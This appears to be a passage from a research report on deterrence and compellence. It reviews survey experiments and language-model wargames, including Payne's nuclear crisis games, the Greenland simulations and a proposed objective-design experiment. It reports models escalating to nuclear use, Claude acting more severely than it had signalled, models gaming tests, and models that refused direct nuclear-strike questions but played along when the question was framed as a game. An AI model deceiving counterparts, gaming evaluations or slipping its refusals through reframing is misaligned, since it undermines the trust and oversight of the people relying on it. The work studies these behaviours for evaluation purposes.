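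A draft reported by ANI (2026) at the end of October did include numbers, such as reopening the strait within seven days. One of its options was to send the highly enriched uranium to a third country, which Iran ruled out in November, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). An objective fixed in June would have counted dilution inside Iran as success, but one written from the October draft might not have. Iranian negotiators could reasonably ask which objective they had to meet to end the blockade.

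On 4 December, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would make no concessions over the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Three days later, the talks were still stalled, the blockade continued, and British maritime authorities had recorded five attacks on tankers in the region since the preceding Friday, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). American officials say the blockade will soon force concessions, but an Iranian spokesman said those officials were consoling themselves.

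Araghchi said that the Americans had betrayed every negotiation halfway through, by starting a war or breaking what they had agreed. Washington blames Iran's attacks on shipping. But the dates give his complaint some force, since bombs fell in June 2025, two days before a scheduled round of talks, and again in February 2026, the same month as another round. Even a demand that specified what Iran must do and by when would not by itself give Iran credible assurance that the bombing would stop if it obeyed.

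## Experiments on how people respond to threats and demands

Iran may have held out over the strait because giving way would be humiliating, because it expected more bombing whatever it did, or because it thought it could outlast the United States. We can't tell from a single crisis which of these reasons mattered. Experimenters can try to separate them by randomly assigning people different versions of the same dispute and comparing their answers. The results are mostly about saving face and about assurance that complying will end the punishment. An objective for compellence has to account for both, while one for deterrence can often leave them out.

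### "Don't" and "you must"

Johnson (1971), in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, mentions an unpublished study that compared deterrent and compellent wording. Threats that said "don't do it" got the most compliance, and those that said "you must do that" got the least. This supports Schelling, but Johnson gives no sample size and no compliance rate for the compellent threats. The deterrent threats also ruled out only a few of the other player's options, whereas an order to do one particular thing rules out all the others. Players may have been reacting more to the loss of options than to the type of threat. In a game with only two options, "don't choose A" and "you must choose B" would require the same thing, so any difference in compliance would come from the wording.

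Johnson's own experiment used only a deterrent threat. Twenty male students each raced an accomplice across a map towards goals worth different numbers of points, and the points determined the students' pay. After the student's first move, the accomplice sent him a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went to the best goal. That goal was worth 3,000 points, and the next best was worth 1,000. For half the students, a man plotted the moves on a large wall map. For the other half, an attractive woman did so, because earlier research suggested that male students would worry more about how they looked to her.

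With the man watching, nine of the ten students complied at once and the other complied later. With the woman watching, two complied at once, four complied later and four never did. Concern about losing face can therefore weaken deterrence too. But Johnson counted only students who had already moved towards the best goal, so they had to turn round visibly to comply. A student who got the note before his first move could have headed for another goal as if he had always meant to. The relevant difference may be whether the target has already started, which also distinguishes the two versions of the valley.

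### When harm hardens resolve

The harm that usually comes with compellence can make a target more determined. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) surveyed 1,761 Americans online in February 2016, who all read about a tense dispute with China over American military access to the East China Sea. Of those who read nothing more, 40 percent were willing to use force to assert the American claim, compared with 64 percent of those who also read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war was 42 percent in the first group and 58 percent in the second.

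The attack might have changed people's minds by revealing that China was more aggressive than they had thought. To test this, the researchers told two other groups about a Chinese pilot making dangerous passes at an American plane. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The two groups judged China's intentions and strength similarly, but support for force was 46 percent after the near miss and 58 percent after the collision. The collision had no statistically significant effect on how many military deaths or how much risk of war people would accept. Deaths hardened opinion only when they happened in a confrontation, since resolve did not change measurably in a fifth group, which read that a pilot had crashed in a storm on a routine patrol.

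No group read an ultimatum with terms and a deadline, so these results concern harmful acts. Dafoe and colleagues also count brute force as "coercion". The shoot-down could even count as enforcing a deterrent threat, because China wanted to keep American planes out of the area. The experiment therefore shows a problem with inflicting harm, which affects compellence more than deterrence only because compellers more often have to start by inflicting some.

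In this survey, one death moved opinion away from conceding, whereas a planner that models Red as weighing only costs will predict that each new loss brings Red closer to leaving the valley. A compellent objective should therefore count deaths caused by the pressure separately from the pressure. Reviewers should treat a plan that relies on killing people as less likely to succeed than its cost to Red suggests.

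### A reputation for stopping

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested how people respond to a compellent demand stated in words. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise the United States in an imaginary crisis. China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatened "active measures" if the United States refused.

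The researchers varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region and what China had done after an earlier agreement to divide some islands with Vietnam. In one version China had kept the agreement for five years, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

| Change in the scenario | Belief in China's threat | Belief that China would stop if the US conceded | Willingness to resist |
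|---|---|---|---|
| China had kept its earlier agreement | No measurable change | Up 0.34 points | Down 0.29 points |
| China was the stronger side | Up 0.40 points | Down 0.18 points | Down 0.18 points |

The first two outcomes use five-point scales and the third a four-point scale. The researchers estimate that a reputation for restraint made people about 13 percent less willing to resist, without weakening the threat. Greater power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, as Pauly's assurance dilemma predicts. Here the effect on the threat was larger, so power still helped China overall. The researchers note that this could reverse when the target already believes the threat, because extra power would then do little except make the target fear further demands.

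The experiment had no deterrent version, so it can't show whether assurance matters less in deterrence. People may also find it easier to concede islands that an ally administers than to concede their own. China's reputation had a clear effect on average, but it accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in people's willingness to resist.

Keeping its promises can help Blue beyond the present crisis. One kept agreement with Vietnam made Americans more willing to concede five years later. A planner that scores only Red's withdrawal from this valley would ignore that benefit, and might break a promise to Red when keeping it would have helped Blue with somebody else.

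The public may hold leaders less firmly to their assurances than to their threats. In a survey experiment by Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), a president lost support for entering a conflict after promising to stay out, but lost more for dropping a threat.

### Threats carried out by a machine

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether people take a threat more seriously when a machine will carry it out. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Participants first read a warning that named no punishment. They then read that Russia would respond with at least one nuclear weapon, launched either on Putin's decision or automatically by an AI system. By Sechser's rule this is deterrence, because NATO has not yet used its missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz call the classification "somewhat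 subjective", because Russia also wants NATO to abandon an existing promise to defend Estonia.

In the first sample, naming the nuclear punishment cut support for crossing Russia's line from 54 to 45 percent. It also increased support for military spending, so a threat can work while making its target more hostile. The result may differ from that of the shoot-down because these respondents could still avoid the harm. Every version defined the line equally precisely, so the result supports stating the punishment clearly but doesn't show whether a precise demand helps.

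The next table compares the automated threat with the one that Putin controlled.

| Sample | Expected chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross it | Expected chance of a strike by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
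| 117 British members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Participants in the first sample read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the other two samples because a real system might let a person override the computer.

People who fear an accident fear suffering the harm even after complying, which weakens the assurance. In the first sample, this fear rose about as much as belief in the threat did, so the two changes should have cancelled out under the earlier compliance inequality. Yet 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when a machine was in charge, compared with 11 percent when Putin was. Perhaps they wanted to end the crisis before the machine made a mistake. In the second sample, automation made no significant difference to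 what people would do, which is closer to what the inequality predicts.

The members of Parliament thought the machine was no more likely to strike, but they were still less willing to risk it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their own estimates, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. If the second explanation is right, the target of a machine's threat might lose less face by yielding, because yielding to an unpredictable system looks less like submitting to a rival.

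Applying this to compellence would be risky. The Russian system had a simple trigger, the launch of a missile or an aircraft. A system enforcing Red's withdrawal would have to decide on day 20 whether six departures out of ten were enough, and Red could not explain to it that the road had flooded. People would have good reason to fear more mistakes. The experiment also automated only the punishment, so it gives no evidence on whether Red would be reassured if a machine lifted the embargo. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings are no reason for states to automate nuclear weapons.

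### From respondents to cabinets

Experiments like these can show which way a change in a threat moves opinion, and elites often move in the same direction as the public. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which the two groups' responses differed in direction in fewer than 2 percent of cases and in size in just over 10 percent. Other research has found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and Schwartz and Horowitz's own results on credibility fit that pattern. Cebul and colleagues argue that officials are better than the public at thinking several moves ahead, so they should pay at least as much attention to assurances.

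A cabinet's decision involves more than its members' separate opinions. Ministers argue, read intelligence reports, can message the other side privately, and must live with the result. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, much as China did in the 2016 survey's scenario. Kennedy's military commanders wanted to strike back, but he offered Khrushchev a deal instead. Dafoe and colleagues give this as an example of a leader managing a provocation. A planner that used the survey's 24-point rise in support for force to predict Kennedy's response would have been badly wrong.

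### Putting a number on face

Blue's planner can weigh loss of face against the harm Blue threatens only if both are in the same units, but surveys mostly report percentages of people. A rise from 40 to 64 percent in support for force doesn't measure how much more harm China would have to threaten to offset it.

Johnson's game comes closer, because the stakes were in points. If the four students who never complied were certain of the fine, they gave up at least 1,000 points to avoid turning back, since the fine would have cancelled everything they won at the best goal. If they thought the other player was bluffing, they may have placed no value on saving face. We can't tell from the reported results which explanation is right.

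Face cost can also change during a crisis. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses evidence from China to show that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Red's leader could therefore raise his own face cost by invoking a provocation in a speech the day after Blue entered its estimate.

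Any single figure for Red's loss of face would be falsely precise, but Blue could test its plan against a range. In the earlier example, Red loses 40 by leaving the valley and Blue threatens harm of 100. Suppose Red trusts Blue's assurances and its loss of face is between 5 and 25. Red will then comply only if it thinks the chance of harm is above a threshold between 45 and 65 percent, depending on the loss of face. If Red thinks Blue is 80 percent likely to carry out the threat, the threat works across the whole range. At 55 percent, it works only if the loss of face is below 15, and a person should decide whether to rely on that.

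### Letting Red comply privately

Blue could instead try to reduce the target's loss of face by making threats in private, as Johnson recommends. Blue might lose little credibility by doing so. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) found that both kinds of threat made a country seem more likely to stand firm, and that public threats had only a slightly larger effect. The published version gives the sample as 1,203 US citizens. The experiment tested how observers judge the country making the threat, not whether a target gives way more readily when nobody will find out.

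Private compliance is also harder for a planner to verify. Suppose Red agrees to leave but calls the withdrawal a routine rotation. Blue can still count the ten units leaving by satellite, but a rotation normally brings replacements, so Blue has to wait longer to tell whether Red has complied.

With a 21-day hold period, the earlier timetable allowed any deadline from day 14 to day 20. If Blue adds a week to watch for replacements, the latest workable deadline becomes day 13, which is too early for Red. Blue then has to sustain the embargo for longer or accept weaker proof. Inspectors on the ground could settle the matter sooner, but they might draw the attention that Red was trying to avoid.

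Secrecy may also shift some of the embarrassment to Blue. If Blue lifts the embargo without saying that Red complied, its own public may think it has backed down. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, the president lost more support by backing down. Blue could avoid this by keeping the threat private too, but an embargo is hard to hide once it has begun.

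## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Most people in those survey experiments took the role of the target of a threat. A language model can play the target, the coercer or both, and researchers can set its goal, rerun the crisis and read the reasoning it writes before each move. Simulated crises therefore come closer than surveys to testing a planner, although most of their designers mainly wanted to know whether the models would start a nuclear war.

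### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model controlled eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 kinds of action. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers scored each action by its severity and did not measure whether a country had achieved its aims, so a threat that worked scored the same as one that failed.

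In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the framing of the scenario, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

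### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, designed longer games in which each side could build a reputation. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with better nuclear forces and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

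On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options such as sanctions or a nuclear test. Payne had given each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Using a tactical nuclear weapon against a military target was 450. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the move with a more severe one and told only the side that had chosen the original move.

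The rules for winning matter as much as the choice of models. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Territory therefore changed hands by formula, whether or not the losing side agreed, which is closer to brute force than to coercion.

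The formula also rewarded escalation directly, which makes the amount of escalation less surprising. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached the level of threatening cities. Full nuclear attacks on cities happened three times. Gemini chose one, in a scenario that included a warning of an imminent enemy strike. The other two were accidents that followed less severe choices by GPT-5.2.

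### When the game has a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline after 12, 15 or 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. The wins in the table exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with a deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
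| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its win rate rose from 0 to 75 percent. The median of its most severe action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (halfway between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning before destroying them).

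In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits in a scenario that allowed "no partial victory". GPT-5.2, which was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to using a nuclear weapon was "certain strategic defeat". It used one and won. An all-or-nothing rule led the planner in the valley to the same kind of gamble on day 18.

These deadlines ended the game for both sides without requiring either to do anything, so they are more like the review horizon of a deterrent objective than the deadline a compellent demand needs. Suppose Blue's planner gets a full score if the valley is empty on day 90 and zero otherwise. If a Red unit is still inside on day 89, the planner has the same reason to gamble as GPT-5.2 had. Payne's result therefore suggests that all-or-nothing scoring on a fixed date can encourage gambling under either kind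 of objective.

The deadline also may not have caused the change. The open-ended games used different scenarios, about a test of alliance leadership and a shift in the balance of power. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines had wording that encouraged nuclear use. In one, success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the other, "all options must be considered" because the enemy meant to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

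Two details suggest that the deadline had some effect. The text about the minerals never mentioned nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 used them in both of its games with that text. Payne also reports, without giving figures, that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in the scenario about an imminent enemy strike during earlier rounds without an enforced deadline.

The samples are very small. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six had a deadline. If the wins had fallen randomly among the twelve games, this would have happened about 3 percent of the time. The opponents also differed, since GPT-5.2 faced Claude in three of the four open-ended games but only three of the eight with a deadline. The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed, so the experiment shows at most that one model reacted strongly to deadlines.

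### Threats and concessions

The models' threats seldom made an opponent back down. Payne could observe the opponent's next move after 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 percent of them. For actual nuclear use, the paper puts the de-escalation rate at 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another. Payne infers that the models treated nuclear weapons as tools of compellence rather than deterrence.

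The 25 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. Nuclear threats worked fairly well if that rate was 10 percent, but made matters worse if it was 40 percent.

Payne also examined 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of them. In the other 73 percent they either escalated or carried on as before, and Payne counts both as failure. That success condition suits compellent threats, but a deterrent threat such as "if you advance any further, we will respond" succeeds when the other side stays where it is. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, and at least some of them were plainly deterrent, so deterrence may have worked more than 27 percent of the time.

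Even so, deterrence mostly failed in the ordinary sense. Both sides had nuclear weapons in every game, but this rarely prevented their use. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly believable, yet nuclear weapons were in use by turn four and the game was over by turn seven. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had a larger share of nuclear power than its opponents and still lost every time, because they had learned to predict its restraint. Payne's games therefore do not support the idea that models can deter but cannot compel.

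Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that conceded would normally lose territory on that turn, and the rules let the other side take more on the next. The only settlement available was surrender. A player could therefore expect about as much harm after conceding as after refusing, so it had no reason to comply.

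The models chose "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to their pre-crisis positions, 45 times, or in about 7 percent of their moves. Payne gives this option a value of zero and classes it as the status quo instead of a concession. But a state that had sent ten units into a valley and then returned them to the start line would have complied fully with a compellent demand to withdraw, so whether the models ever complied depends partly on how Payne classifies this option.

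Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation, 70 percent of its actions were more severe than it had announced. An opponent that noticed this would have had little reason to believe an assurance from Claude. The mismatch may not weaken Claude's threats, because the opponent learns that Claude does at least as much as it announces. No model ever told its opponent that an accident was unintended, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. The opponents took the accidents for deliberate attacks.

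### Where the escalation comes from

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes the experiment most relevant to compellent goals. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

| Set-up | Red's goal | What happened |
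|---|---|---|
| First | Red set its own | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
| Second, with new tactical nuclear weapons for Red | Red set its own | No war and no demonstrations |
| Third | Resolve the dispute on Red's terms | Nuclear use |

Resolving the dispute on Red's terms presumably means making Blue give something up, so the goal appears to be compellent, though League and Dawson don't call it that. Their phrase would also allow Red to take the land by force, which isn't coercion. The objective lacks nearly everything that the valley example needed. Nobody told Red which terms would be enough, what to do if Blue offered half of them, or when to stop.

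The comparison also changed two things at once, because Red had no assigned goal in the first two set-ups and an ambitious one in the third. Having any assigned goal may have led Red to use nuclear weapons, in which case it might also have used them if ordered to hold its own side of the border. League and Dawson ran each set-up only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right.

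They compare their suggestion, that escalation depends on the goals a game gives its players, with two other explanations. Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models. He suspects that GPT-5.2 became cautious because developers trained it towards answers that human raters preferred, and that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this caution. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the text that models learn from. Writers on nuclear strategy have written much more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or living with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data.

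Panda and Reddie's explanation is plausible, and it fits Pauly's count of thirteen threats for every assurance in American strategy documents. But they don't test it with an experiment, and the training text can't fully explain the models' behavior. All three of Payne's models presumably learned from much the same strategic literature, yet in the same alliance scenario Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Differences between the models must explain some of this gap. The players in League and Dawson's first two set-ups had also read Schelling, and they avoided war.

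The three explanations are compatible. The training text may teach a model coercive moves, later training may make it reluctant to use them, and the goal may determine whether it stays reluctant. The goal is the most useful of the three for someone writing an objective to study, because it is the only one they control.

Letting players write moves in their own words creates a further problem, because someone has to decide what each move leads to. If another language model does this, its output also determines whether a threat worked. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists escalation through adjudication among the ways such games can fail, and argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Adjudication is a particular problem for a compellent objective, because success depends on Red deciding to leave. An adjudicator biased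 towards the view that pressure works might simply write that Red withdrew.

League and Dawson propose a controlled test with one fixed version of one model in one scenario. Some players would choose from a menu and others would describe their own moves. Within each group, some would set their own goals and others would receive one. They estimate the test would take a few hundred runs. The test would show whether assigned goals cause escalation. To show whether compellent goals cause more escalation than deterrent ones, the researchers would also have to vary the kind of goal.

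Running a simulation many times won't by itself remove a model's biases. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model may similarly handle a blockade the way Kennedy did because its training data includes accounts of Kennedy, and a thousand runs would repeat the same answer.

### Greenland with eight models

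Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, varied the framing of a crisis on a much larger scale. The crisis was American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3. Each game lasted five rounds, and in each round every player chose one of eight actions. The four that counted as escalation were military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance.

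In the plain version, 10.7 percent of the actions were escalatory. The share rose to 28.6 percent when the prompt presented an American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility. It increased for all eight models, least for Claude Opus 4.7 and most for Kimi K2.6. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, 10.9 percent of the actions were escalatory.

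Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can largely offset a coercive framing. Their design supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the legal and coercive prompts were separate conditions. Models given only the legal prompt had an escalation rate of 10.9 percent, much as they did with no special prompt. A fourth condition mixed the two framings, and the paper's averages imply an escalation rate there of very roughly 25 percent, much closer to the rate under the coercive framing than to the rate with no special prompt.

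We can learn little about objectives from these results, because the coercive prompt changed how all six players saw the crisis and the escalation rate pools their actions. If Denmark and NATO responded to American pressure with military exercises, the rate would rise just as it would after an American threat, even though Denmark would be trying to deter and the United States to compel. A planner's author would want separate escalation rates for deterrence and compellence.

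Adl and Williams concluded from response times and costs that a stand-in program, not the models, had produced 1,160 of the 3,615 recorded games. None of the Danish or Chinese games was clearly genuine, so they base their main results on the English ones. But their English sample is the same size as the full set of 2,572 English games, so it appears to include 317 from the stand-in program and 70 of uncertain origin, together about 15 percent of the sample. These games probably don't account for a near-tripling of escalation, but somebody should repeat the analysis without them.

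The stand-in games cast more doubt on another finding. Adl and Williams found 58 games in which the United States obtained concessions without any coercion, and 49 of them were in Danish or Chinese. The patient five-round strategy that they attribute to DeepSeek may therefore have come partly or wholly from the stand-in program.

### Turning the escalation down

Escalation is easy to reduce if that is the only goal. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They chose it as a hard test because it had little safety training. They tried two kinds of change that any user could make: lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

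| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model what to think about worked much better than telling it facts about escalation. When told to consider de-escalation, it took no nuclear actions, though these had already been rare, at 0.08 per country per simulation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

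The researchers also acknowledge that their experiment doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. A country that did nothing for 14 days would have scored very well. Doing nothing may be right for deterrence when no one is planning an attack, but a compellent plan that applies no pressure usually fails. The de-escalation prompt may have made the model better at coercion by leading it to use smaller threats and offer more assurances. It may equally have made the model stop trying to coerce. To find out, an experimenter would have to score compliance and escalation separately.

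*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which an AI's objective penalised escalation but had no clear aim. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and military representatives from NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. The instructions gave the AI weighted Russian priorities and subtracted points for the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

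The AI kept its pressure below open conflict for all five turns. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés found much of this realistic. Wolfe credits the penalty with keeping the AI cautious. This is likely, but there was only one game, and no version without the penalty to compare it with.

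The participants also noticed that the pressure sometimes seemed to continue regardless of what NATO did, and that the AI was never clear about the outcome it was working towards. At one point it proposed an environmental conference that served no visible Russian purpose. Both faults would ruin a compellent plan, because NATO would have no reason to give way and would not know what giving way involved. They would matter less for deterrence, since steady pressure around the platform might have been enough to keep Norway from boarding it. Wolfe recommends giving the AI a defined strategic objective at the start of the next game.

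### Newer models and newer tests

The companies behind Payne's three models have all since released stronger ones, and the eight models in the Greenland study are no longer the newest either. League and Dawson don't name the model they used. GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines may not carry over to its successors. Later training may have removed it, or more capable models may be better at noticing that a game is about to end.

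Later tests have varied other things instead of repeating Payne's comparison. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) puts nine models in a contest over an imaginary resource and changes only the language of the prompt. One of the two countries has nuclear weapons, and if it launches them, it eliminates the other and wins. This builds brute force into the success condition, as "no Red units in the valley" did. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's play in a game may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give a staff officer who asked seriously.

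*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on 3 December, describes it as a way to evaluate models before governments use them to inform decisions. The benchmark groups its scenarios by area of nuclear policy, and one area, such as escalation, can include both deterrent and compellent threats.

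### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given the same model otherwise matching deterrent and compellent objectives. Payne came closest, by naming one side the aggressor and the other the defender in every game. The aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, about what chance would produce. But both sides won by the same territorial formula, so neither was really trying to deter or compel.

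The usual version of the valley makes a fair comparison difficult because Red's units start outside it for deterrence and inside it for compellence, so any difference in the results could come from the starting positions. An experimenter could instead put all ten units halfway up the valley, beside a bridge. One Blue planner would have to keep them from crossing the bridge, and the other would have to make them go back to the border. The map, the forces, the model and Red's instructions would be the same for both planners. In some games Red should have no intention of crossing, to show how much of the deterrent score a plan of doing nothing would earn.

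This would test whether compellence is harder to achieve. To test whether it is harder to specify, the experimenter could write each objective twice, once as a single sentence and once with all four parts of a coercive objective. If a vague objective hurts compellence more than deterrence, the longer version should improve the compellent planner's results more than the deterrent planner's. The scoring would have to rule out destroying Red's units as a way to succeed, and record whether Blue eased the pressure once Red complied. It should also rely on records that the planner can't alter, because models have often gamed other tests.

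The experiment needs more games than is usual in this field, but a computer can easily run that many. Suppose the deterrent planner succeeds in 40 percent of its games and the compellent planner in 30 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires about 350 games with each objective. Detecting a ten-point difference in how much the longer wording helps requires about 700 games with each of the four versions, or about 2,800 in all.
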